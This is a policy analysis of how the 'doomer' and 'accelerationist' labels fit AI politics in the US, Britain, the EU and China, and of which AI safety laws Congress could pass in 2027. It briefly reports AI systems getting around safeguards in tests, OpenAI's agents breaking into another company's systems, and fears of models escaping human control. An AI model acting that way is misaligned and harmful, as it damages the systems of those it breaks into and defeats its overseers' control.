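The voters in these polls and focus groups talk much more about bills, jobs and children than about catastrophe, which also counts against Sacks's theory that wealthy donors taught Americans to distrust AI. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, 38% of parents worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, and 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their own job within two years.

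The Senate race in Michigan came closest to a vote on catastrophic risk from AI. The Democratic nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" in October and wanted to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also wanted to slow AI down, though a pro-AI group spent about $1 million to help him. El-Sayed won, but no major candidate in the race wanted to speed AI up.

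## Do leaders outside the United States divide the same way?

Leaders outside the United States mostly don't divide into accelerationists and doomers. British, European and Chinese leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is, but many of them want both faster adoption and stricter safety rules. When European Union leaders held their first long discussion of AI, in November 2026, they talked mainly about Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

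The words seem to have stayed mostly in the United States. Foreign journalists use them, and in September 2026 the French news agency AFP published a guide to "doomers and boosters". But neither word appears in the declaration on frontier AI that leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed that month, or in China's official reply to the American lab leaders who had asked to slow down. The nearest equivalent is "fear-mongering", which a Chinese spokesman used, probably about a different fear.

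### Britain's renamed institute

Britain's Labour government started 2025 with a plan to use AI for economic growth. It wanted to create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world", according to the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). The previous government had founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. He said the change would help Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*.

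Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three days earlier, so the new name looked like a concession to Washington, and may partly have been one. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, both of which Vance had complained about there.

But Kyle kept the institute working on the dangers that worry doomers most. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) said it would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud. He also told the Commons, citing a report led by Yoshua Bengio, that the government had to consider that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Under its new name, the institute continued to test frontier models, including Anthropic's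 Mythos in 2026.

Kyle argued for doing both because he thought growth depends on safety. He told Parliament that none of the prosperity AI could bring was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks". People in the American debate usually assume that safety slows development, but Kyle treated it as necessary for moving quickly, because a bank or a hospital won't rely on a system it doesn't trust. His argument is convincing for fraud and hacking, where a test can find a flaw and the company can fix it, but it doesn't help a minister decide what to do about a very useful model that can't be made safe.

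That day, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to find ways for AI to help the economy grow. Eight months later, David Sacks accused the company of damaging the American startup economy by spreading fear.

Some members of Parliament think this approach is too gentle. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, the group that wants superintelligence banned, ran the campaign. Its backers included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not yet introduced a bill.

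This is the closest British parallel to the American split, and it too runs through the parties instead of between them. But Britain has less power over the outcome. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the other leading labs are American, and a British law could do little to them beyond keeping their products out of Britain. Kyle seemed to take the speed of AI development as given. He told the Munich audience that it "shows no signs of slowing down" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*) and did not suggest that a British minister could change it.

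### Europe's rules and the September call

The European Union has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since 2024, and has spent much of the time since trying to make it less burdensome. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

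Three months later, the leaders of the member states met to discuss Europe's competitiveness. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, reported "unanimous agreement" to push ahead with simplifying EU rules in general (Costa (2026), in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*).

An American would probably call the Commission's proposed delay acceleration, but it left the most relevant part of the AI Act largely alone. Since August 2025 the Act has required the makers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. The delay therefore changed very little for people who fear that AI will escape human control, while people worried about a biased program rejecting their job applications stood to wait more than a year longer for protection.

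In September 2026, nine days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement. The signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems, and that scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks.

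The signatories called for safety measures but did not ask anyone to slow down. They wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted United Nations members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify that countries follow them, and call governments together when AI passes agreed levels of ability.

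This goes well beyond Trump's June order, which left companies free to refuse testing. But the signatories did not say who would make the testing mandatory, or whether a company could release a model that failed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) points out that the United States and China were missing, and the first list had no British or French leader either. Nearly all the companies whose models would need testing are based in those four countries, so the signatories had fairly little to lose by signing.

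If "doomer" means anyone who wants AI regulated, as it did when Sacks complained about state bills, everyone who signed the statement is a doomer. That includes Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, whose government was proud of how quickly the Irish had taken up AI, so you would learn little about the signatories from the label. Microsoft, which sells AI, ranked Ireland first in Europe for adoption in a report published the day after the statement (NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026)).

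Three weeks later, Martin urged critics of AI to focus on its positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). His government was hosting an AI conference in Dublin at the time, with robots and smart glasses on display and protesters outside. The government used the event to launch a declaration on "trusted, safe and sovereign AI" (Carolan, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*, 2026).

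At the same conference Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described her vision of Europe as the "AI continent". She also said that hacking and "rogue AI" incidents undermine trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Like Kyle, she treats an AI that misbehaves as an obstacle to getting people to use AI.

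The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had his own declaration on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants promised to work on a common way to evaluate frontier models and said they aimed to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, the leading French AI company, signed and promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French group that campaigns for AI safety, thought the document was too weak.

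### Did anyone in Dublin ask to slow down?

When the EU's 27 leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, none was reported as asking for AI development to slow down, either in the meeting or in public remarks. The meeting was private, so one of them may have raised the idea without it being reported.

The strongest warning came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, one of two outsiders Costa had invited to brief the leaders; the other was Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Hinton, who had signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, said humanity could be "toast" if it can't control AI, according to Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027.

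Most of the reported discussion was about money and independence. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (Mercer, 2026) describes a note prepared for the meeting that listed Europe's reliance on overseas suppliers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. Costa wanted Europe to adopt AI faster and reduce its "critical dependencies". Von der Leyen said that the EU expected to raise about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centers, and that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider technological ambitions (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). The gigafactories were already behind schedule because member states were fighting over the next EU budget, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

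The amounts help explain why a slowdown didn't come up. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that American frontier labs had spent tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure in 2025 alone. Leaders who think their countries are that far behind are unlikely to ask how to slow down.

A slowdown at the frontier might suit Europe, since it would give Mistral time to catch up, but European governments can't bring one about by themselves. They can keep a model out of their market, which is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers, but they can't stop an American lab from training it. Forsdick (2026), in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*, reported that "European tech leaders" had joined the calls to slow down, but the companies in the headline, Anthropic and Microsoft, are both American.

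Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden (2026) describe the choice for a medium-sized economy differently. It can adopt foreign frontier models and depend on the countries that control them, which might cut off access or keep the best models for themselves. It can limit its use of AI to stay independent, but risk falling permanently behind. The researchers prefer a third option, in which such countries pool their computing power, energy, data and skilled people to build frontier models.

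People's views on the danger of AI don't determine where they stand on this choice. A European who wanted to use AI as quickly as possible would buy the best American models today. Someone who cared more about independence would wait for a European model or pay extra for a weaker one, and so would adopt AI more slowly for a reason unrelated to catastrophe. Costa's two aims, faster adoption and less dependence, conflict as long as the best models are American.

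American doomers would also see a drawback to pooling resources, because a European frontier lab would add another competitor to a race that they think already has too many.

### China's answer

American opponents of a slowdown usually say that it would hand the lead to China. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in response to a reporter's question that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive" development for everyone's benefit.

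Sacks had used almost the same word against Anthropic a year earlier, but he meant fear of AI. Guo more likely meant fear of China. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), Amodei had warned in his essay that everyone, Americans included, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, and had urged the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping within days, and AI was expected to be on the agenda.

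Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, developed the point in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The Chinese experts it quoted thought that Amodei and House Speaker Mike Johnson both wanted to hold China back and keep America ahead, and disagreed only about method. These experts were not officials, but the newspaper rarely prints anything the government would object to.

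They have a point about those two men, but their description doesn't fit Bernie Sanders, who wants to negotiate with China to ban superintelligence.

Another article in the paper sounds much more like something an American doomer would write. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) argued that declaring a winner of the AI race would clearly not make the shared risks of AI disappear. People who want a pause make the same argument.

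China's official position combines safety and development. In June the spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", as reported in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). She cited China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as evidence of its good intentions. In the initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, the Chinese government called for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. Founding the organization would also give China a good deal of influence over the rules.

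At home, China's government has pushed companies and public services to use AI as widely as possible, but it also regulates them. Since 2023, companies have had to put chatbots through a security assessment and register them with regulators before offering them to the public. The assessments deal largely with forbidden political content, so they are weak evidence that China is careful about losing control of AI. But they show that a country can review AI products before release and still stay within months of the frontier, a point that American opponents of review tend to leave out.

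Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. That was the most important question, because Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both made it a condition. China has an obvious reason not to answer, since its best models are behind the American ones and would stay behind if everyone slowed down equally.

### The Pope

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, he told a group of AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems legal rights could obscure who is responsible for what they do. He also said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, above all international ones, to put them into practice.

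The last of the Pope's requests is close to what the 20 countries asked for in September, but his reasons are different. Most doomers want people to keep control of AI because they think a powerful system might do something terrible. The Pope would object even if the system worked perfectly. Suppose a program decided which prisoners to release and made fewer mistakes than any judge. A doomer in the narrow sense would have little reason to object, and an accelerationist would want every court to use it. The Pope would still want a person to make the decision and answer for it.

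## Do two labels describe the camps that exist?

Two labels describe the dispute over speed fairly well, but not much else. People who agree about how fast AI should develop often disagree about who should own it, how to deal with China and which dangers matter most. Writers who have tried to sort the people involved have come up with three to six groups.

### The rival maps

The news agency AFP published the simplest guide to the camps in September 2026, three days after Amodei asked for a slower pace. It placed a cautious middle between doomers and accelerationists. The version eNCA published names investors, executives and researchers but no elected politicians, so it describes the dispute within the industry better than it describes American politics. The middle consists of large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which AFP thought were trying to stay out of a political fight.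 But the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just supported Amodei's call, so part of the middle had already taken a side. The two "warring camps" suit AFP's purpose because it writes for news outlets whose readers want to know quickly who is fighting whom.

Gage counts six factions. The Tech Right wants rapid development and one federal law that overrides the states. AI Safety fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for frontier labs, while AI Ethics worries more about bias and discrimination. AI Populists on the left and MAGA Populists on the right both distrust the companies' power. Pragmatists mostly work on the text of bills. Gage relies heavily on campaign finance records, so her account is most detailed for the factions that spend money, and only three of the six spent much on the midterms.

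She objects to a tracker that sorts super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" because those labels hide the factions. The tracker's "pro-safety" side includes both the Anthropic-funded network and the AI populists of Guardrails Alliance.

Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, and the September edition of her guide reads partly like advice to progressive organizers. In it, she writes that every other faction starts by asking what AI is, while the AI Populists ask "who has power?" This flattering description fits Steve Bannon just as well, though he would belong with the MAGA Populists. The two populist factions seem to differ more in party affiliation than in what they object to.

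Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, preferred a contrast between populists and institutionalists. They thought the usual contrast between humans and machines had philosophical merit but little political force. In their account, Trump had made the Republicans the populist party and left the Democrats to defend established institutions, but his December 2025 order against state AI laws broke this pattern because it served economic elites at the expense of consumers.

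This contrast between populists and institutionalists explains the revolt of Trump's populist allies well. It is less helpful with Amodei, or with anyone else whose main fear is losing control of AI, because a populist and an institutionalist could both have that fear. Sanders and Schneier also wanted candidates to campaign against harms from AI, and their contrast puts those candidates on the side of the people. They cited polls in which most voters favored regulation, but those polls don't test whether voters think about AI as populists or institutionalists. An earlier essay on Schneier's website, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, instead divided people by motive into those who fear distant risks, those alarmed by present harms, and those pursuing profit or national security.

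*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, identifies three camps on the right alone: skeptics like Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, techno-optimists like David Sacks, and a large, loosely committed middle that includes most elected Republicans. In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders described four groups, divided by party and by whether they are for or against AI. He warned that this describes politicians, donors and policy experts, and may not describe voters.

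Only one of the maps started from a large body of data. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used about 400,000 tweets from some 740 accounts prominent in AI. An AI model summarized each account's views, and the writer sorted the accounts into five groups by the similarity of their summaries. The groups included "High P(doom)ers", a more moderate "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and "Paradigm Skeptics". People who want to push AI's abilities as far as possible were in a different group from people who want to give everyone open models. This method reduces the mapmaker's influence, but somebody still has to choose the accounts, decide how many groups to keep and name them. People who tweet about AI are also not a representative sample of the people who make laws about it.

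Writers often place the same person or group in different camps, which suggests that the camps are not clearly defined. Saunders counts Alex Bores as a pro-AI Democrat, citing his bill for an "AI Dividend", but AI investors funded a campaign to keep him out of Congress. Saunders puts JD Vance with the accelerationists because of his Paris speech, while Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?* places him between the accelerationists and the skeptics. The American Conservative calls Alliance for a Better Future socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, who compares unrestrained AI development to a runaway train. Gage lists the same group as an ally of the Tech Right.

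### Was it always a false choice?

In May 2026, while the White House was considering reviews of new models, Frazier (2026) wrote in *The End of the AI Binary* that the division between accelerationists and doomers had collapsed and that it "was always a false choice".

Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, began with the cyberattack scare. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that an attacker with little skill could use Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's new model to carry out extensive attacks. American institutions were not ready. Private owners hold between 50 and 85% of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector. Some of these owners are small businesses, and many run old systems that nobody can repair any more. A Pentagon watchdog said that even the Navy had made "minimal progress" on its weaknesses. Frazier argued that the public could wait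 for a model that is very good at hacking, but could not do without hospitals and dams. Someone can therefore want AI to spread quickly and also want to hold back a few dangerous models until hospitals have improved their defenses.

He did not think the president could impose such a delay alone. He wanted Congress to pass a law requiring reviews, with an expiry date so that the rules would not outlast the dangers they were written for.

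The argument is logically convincing. Frazier is also affiliated with the free-market Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, and his compromise is closer to the accelerationists' position than to their opponents'. It works because the delay is short and applies to few models. It doesn't help much if the danger is that the next generation of models could escape human control, since no hospital can prepare for that by updating its software. Whether people want the labs to slow down or see a slowdown as pure loss depends on whether they believe in that danger.

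The collapse did not last. In September Trump said the fear of AI taking over was a hoax, and Basu described Trump's campaign as a "war on AI doomers". AFP wrote that the debate had "hardened into warring camps". The most likely reason is that the question had changed. In May the administration was deciding how to protect banks and hospitals, which left room for compromise, but in September the head of a leading lab was asking everyone at the frontier to slow down.

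It still makes sense to speak of two sides on that question, because a member of Congress can have complicated opinions about AI but has to vote for or against a bill. The American Conservative reports that the Republican middle usually goes along with the techno-optimists and offers the skeptics small concessions, such as asking data centers to pay more for electricity. It counts Ted Cruz in the middle, though he led the Senate fight to block state AI laws. AFP similarly puts OpenAI in the middle, though it describes the company as talking about the dangers "while still accelerating". The middle would be much smaller if it were defined by actions instead of statements.

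### Seven people and five questions

Positions on specific policies are a better test of the two labels than general attitudes. In this table, "yes" is always the answer that favors slower AI development, and a blank means the evidence is missing or unclear.

| | Restrict chip sales to China? | Require safety testing? | Keep state AI laws? | Halt new data centers? | Pause frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
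| Sacks | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trump | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Until there is a federal standard | No | No, but slow it down |
| Klobuchar | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Hawley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Bannon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow it down and ban superintelligence |
| Sanders | Yes, to support a ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are better supported than others. Amy Klobuchar's "yes" on state laws is based on her vote against the 2025 moratorium, which 98 other senators also opposed. Sacks has mocked the idea of a "DMV for AI", but that doesn't quite mean he opposes every required test. Amodei's answer on data centers comes from Anthropic's praise for the White House's plans to build them faster. Trump gets a "partly" because in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a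 quarter of the revenue. Hawley had introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban trade in AI technology with China.

Hawley has also changed his position on data centers. In February 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require data centers to supply their own power, to keep other customers' electric bills from rising. By November, after his party's defeat, he was urging Senate Republicans to pass a moratorium on data centers before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

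If people's views fell on a single line from faster to slower, their answers in a table like this would change from "no" to "yes" in a fixed order along the line. Anyone who wanted the most drastic measure would also want all the milder ones. Five yes-or-no questions can be answered in 32 ways, and only six of those fit any one order.

The seven people's positions on speed fit the two labels surprisingly well, whatever else they disagree about. Sacks answers no to every question, while Sanders always answers yes. Amodei agrees with Sanders on chips and testing but not on data centers, and Hawley agrees with Sanders on all four questions where Hawley's position is clear. This is a problem for people who call the division false.

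The line fits less well than it appears to, because a blank can't count as evidence against it, and Klobuchar has three. The people in the table are also some of the most outspoken in the debate. Most elected Republicans have thought less about AI, so a table of them would be mostly blanks.

ControlAI does not fit this order. It wants to ban superintelligence, the most drastic measure of all, but opposes a halt to data centers. Many people who vote against a local data center may want the reverse, so neither group is simply faster or slower than the other.

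People who answer "yes" also want different policies. Klobuchar would let companies test their own models, while Hawley wants the government to do it. He and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. It also isn't obvious which position on selling chips to China is the accelerationist one, because sales speed up AI in the world as a whole but may shrink America's lead. Sacks wants to sell the chips and Amodei doesn't, though both say they want America to stay ahead. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI, agree with Amodei.

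### Who should own the companies?

In the first week of June 2026, Trump and Sacks disagreed about a question that has little to do with how fast AI should be developed. That Monday, Bernie Sanders argued in The New York Times for a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. A national fund would hold the shares, and the government could use their voting rights to block decisions that might hurt Americans.

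On the Friday, Sacks wrote that he was not a fan of the bill, though he could "almost support" it as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He meant Amodei and Sam Altman, who he said had begun to take back their predictions of massive job losses too late to repair the damage. His serious objection was that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". He told conservatives that a government with its own AI could rewrite history, watch everyone and reward people for approved behavior. In 2025 he had expressed the same fear of an alliance between the state and a few companies.

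Later that day Trump told reporters that he liked the general idea. He described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" of the AI companies, and he expected people to like AI better if they shared in its success. Officials had already held early talks with executives, including Altman, who had first suggested something similar to Trump in early 2025.

In the version of Trump's proposal under discussion, companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and households might receive the returns as dividends. Sanders's bill sought half of each company and a say in how it was run. But both men wanted the public to own part of the industry, and Sacks, who agrees with Trump on nearly everything in the table, thought that was dangerous. The American Conservative found supporters and opponents of public stakes among both the skeptics and the techno-optimists.

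Public ownership also fits awkwardly with a pause. Sanders wrote that the fund would grow as the companies grew. If every household received a check from it, a politician who proposed slowing AI down would also be proposing smaller checks. Trump seems to have understood this, judging by his remark about making people like AI better.

### What the labels do

A politician can use a label to unite people who have little in common except an opponent. According to Basu, Sacks has included former Biden officials in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". An investor who fears regulation and a Republican who has never thought about AI can both oppose a group with that name. Sanders and Bannon use the word "oligarchs" in much the same way, for the people who run technology companies.

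Labels also let people dismiss a warning because of who gave it. Two days after Amodei's essay, *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called him the most annoying chief executive in the country and introduced him as "the effective altruist". Its headline told him to "shut up and dribble", a taunt that a television host had aimed at the basketball player LeBron James in 2018. It is reasonable to ask about a speaker's motives when you can't check what he says, but some of this can be checked, including the fact that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

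Labels hide disagreements among allies, which both sides find useful. On 15 September Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington organized by the Future of Life Institute. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and that Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

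Sanders and Bannon disagreed about almost everything practical. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole technology from the Chinese Communist Party before dealing with AI at home. It is hard to negotiate a joint pause with a country while cutting it off, although the threat could arguably push China to negotiate. Bannon also thought that Congress was too slow and that "this is going to have to be executive action" (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*), but Trump had called the whole danger a hoax the day before.

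Less hostile terms are just as ambiguous. Gage points out that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, and that the Tech Right considers it disguised regulatory capture. "Accountability" can mean testing models or issuing subpoenas. Unions are divided too. Construction workers want the jobs that data centers bring, while a teachers' union helps fund a group that attacks the industry. Among people who fear catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky's allies want to shut down frontier AI, and they disagree about whether Anthropic is a hypocrite or the best hope available.

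No study seems to have measured how these labels affect public opinion. Researchers could adapt Toscano and Stone's experiment on candidates by showing all participants the same warning about AI and telling a random half that critics call the speaker a doomer.

The nearest evidence is about a different label, "Big Tech." Saunders cites a November 2025 survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor, in which seven giant technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2. The name may explain part of that 36-point gap, but part is probably a real difference of opinion, since people can like their phones and search engines and still object to the combined power of the firms that make them. Saunders took the numbers from a report by the Chamber of Progress, a group that is backed by technology companies and wants Democrats to stop attacking those companies.

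How much labels matter also depends on whether voters follow politicians, which political scientists have debated for decades. In one account, voters copy their party leaders' positions, in which case Trump could turn Republicans against AI safety by repeating that it is a hoax. Saunders thinks that people with settled views mostly move to the party that shares them once its leaders have made their position clear. If he is right, Trump's language would drive away some Republicans who distrust AI, as well as persuade others to trust it.

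## What laws could these coalitions pass?

The AI law with the best chance of passing is a narrow one that makes companies test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers. Even that will probably need President Trump's signature. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, but will need a few Republicans to get most bills through the Senate and about 40 across both chambers to override a veto. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws as of 2 December, eleven weeks after Dario Amodei first called for a slower pace.

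### How many Republicans would a bill need?

Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats in the midterms, and 218 votes are enough to pass a bill there. Two more seats depend on runoffs in Louisiana. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats, counting two independents who side with them. But senators who oppose a bill can usually filibuster it, which means debating it indefinitely, unless 60 senators vote to stop them.

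A bill that Trump vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it again. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators.

| Route | House Republicans needed | Senate Republicans needed | Can Trump veto it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation by an existing committee | 0 | 0 | No |
| Budget bill | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ordinary bill | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Ordinary bill passed over a veto | 28 to 30 | 11 | He already has |

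These figures hold only if every Democrat votes yes. If ten Democratic senators voted against a bill because it overrode state laws, its supporters would need 14 Republicans to end debate and 21, nearly half the Republicans in the Senate, to override a veto.

A budget bill avoids the filibuster, but its provisions have to affect the budget. Democrats could use one to pay for a testing center, but would struggle to use one to make companies submit their models. They could also abolish the filibuster with 51 votes, but that would gain them little while Trump could veto whatever they passed.

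The four Republican senators are a small group, and they have not agreed on a bill. John Thune and Ted Cruz have spent months negotiating over an AI safety bill, while Josh Hawley has his own and wants much stricter testing than Cruz does. In September, John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). None of the four was up for election in 2026, so all of them can vote in the new Congress.

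Overriding a veto would be much harder. In September more than a dozen Republicans told a reporter that they took the risks of AI seriously, but an override needs about 40, and some of those who spoke to the reporter might not vote against the president. Two Republican senators lost their primaries in 2026, which gives the others a reason to worry about their own voters. But Republicans may be less willing to follow the president after just losing nine Senate seats under his leadership.

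Congress overrode Trump once in his first term. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Republicans wanted the defense bill more than they wanted to please him, so supporters of an AI safety law might do best to attach it to a similar bill. But Trump had just lost an election and was about to leave office, whereas he now has two years left.

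### The Senate talks on catastrophic risk

Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the most promising bill in September 2026. The bill centered on a plan, described in KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), to require developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, report them and take steps to prevent harm.

The negotiators were also considering a "duty of care", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Drivers and doctors already have such a duty. If a patient sues, the court asks whether the doctor took the precautions a reasonable doctor would have. With a duty of care for AI, Congress would not have to list every precaution, and the standard could rise as safety methods improved. But nobody has settled what a reasonable AI developer does, so a company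 might not find out whether it had done enough until after an accident.

In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), a Senate aide and a lobbyist described how the government might enforce the duty. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

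In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. This preemption is much narrower than the one the Senate rejected in 2025. It would probably affect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with the same kinds of disaster, but it would not have to affect state laws on deepfakes or children's chatbots.

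OpenAI supported the bill more than any other leading company did. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups worried that it would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). The government could send in auditors and block a model, but the commerce secretary would decide whether to use at least some of those powers. A secretary who agreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax might never send an auditor.

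Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to make the tests compulsory. She proposed that scientists at the national laboratories check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. In October she published a broader framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Once Democrats take over the Senate, she is in line to replace Cruz as the committee's chair, so the next version of the bill may look more like hers.

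Trump is the main obstacle. On 14 September he said that existing laws gave the government the tools it needed, which suggested to Rozen that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. But when he signed the White House accord two weeks later, he accepted that its measures might eventually make sense as law. The Senate's bill would be a fairly small step from there, and it would give him some of the preemption he has wanted since 2025.

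### A committee for AI

Several Democratic senators want to start with a select committee, which Congress sets up to deal with a particular subject. Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed one. In September he warned that AI's most serious risks were arriving faster than Congress was prepared for, according to the liberal Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee at the end of that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

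The idea then became part of the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. In a letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested a select committee (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee with members from both chambers and both parties (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). He also promised to advance bills on mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, developers' liability for harm, and the cost of data centers.

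Trump can't veto a committee, because each chamber organizes its own work. The House could set one up with Democratic votes alone. Senators can filibuster a resolution creating a select committee, so Senate Democrats would again need four Republicans. But a Republican can more easily vote for a committee than for a law Trump opposes.

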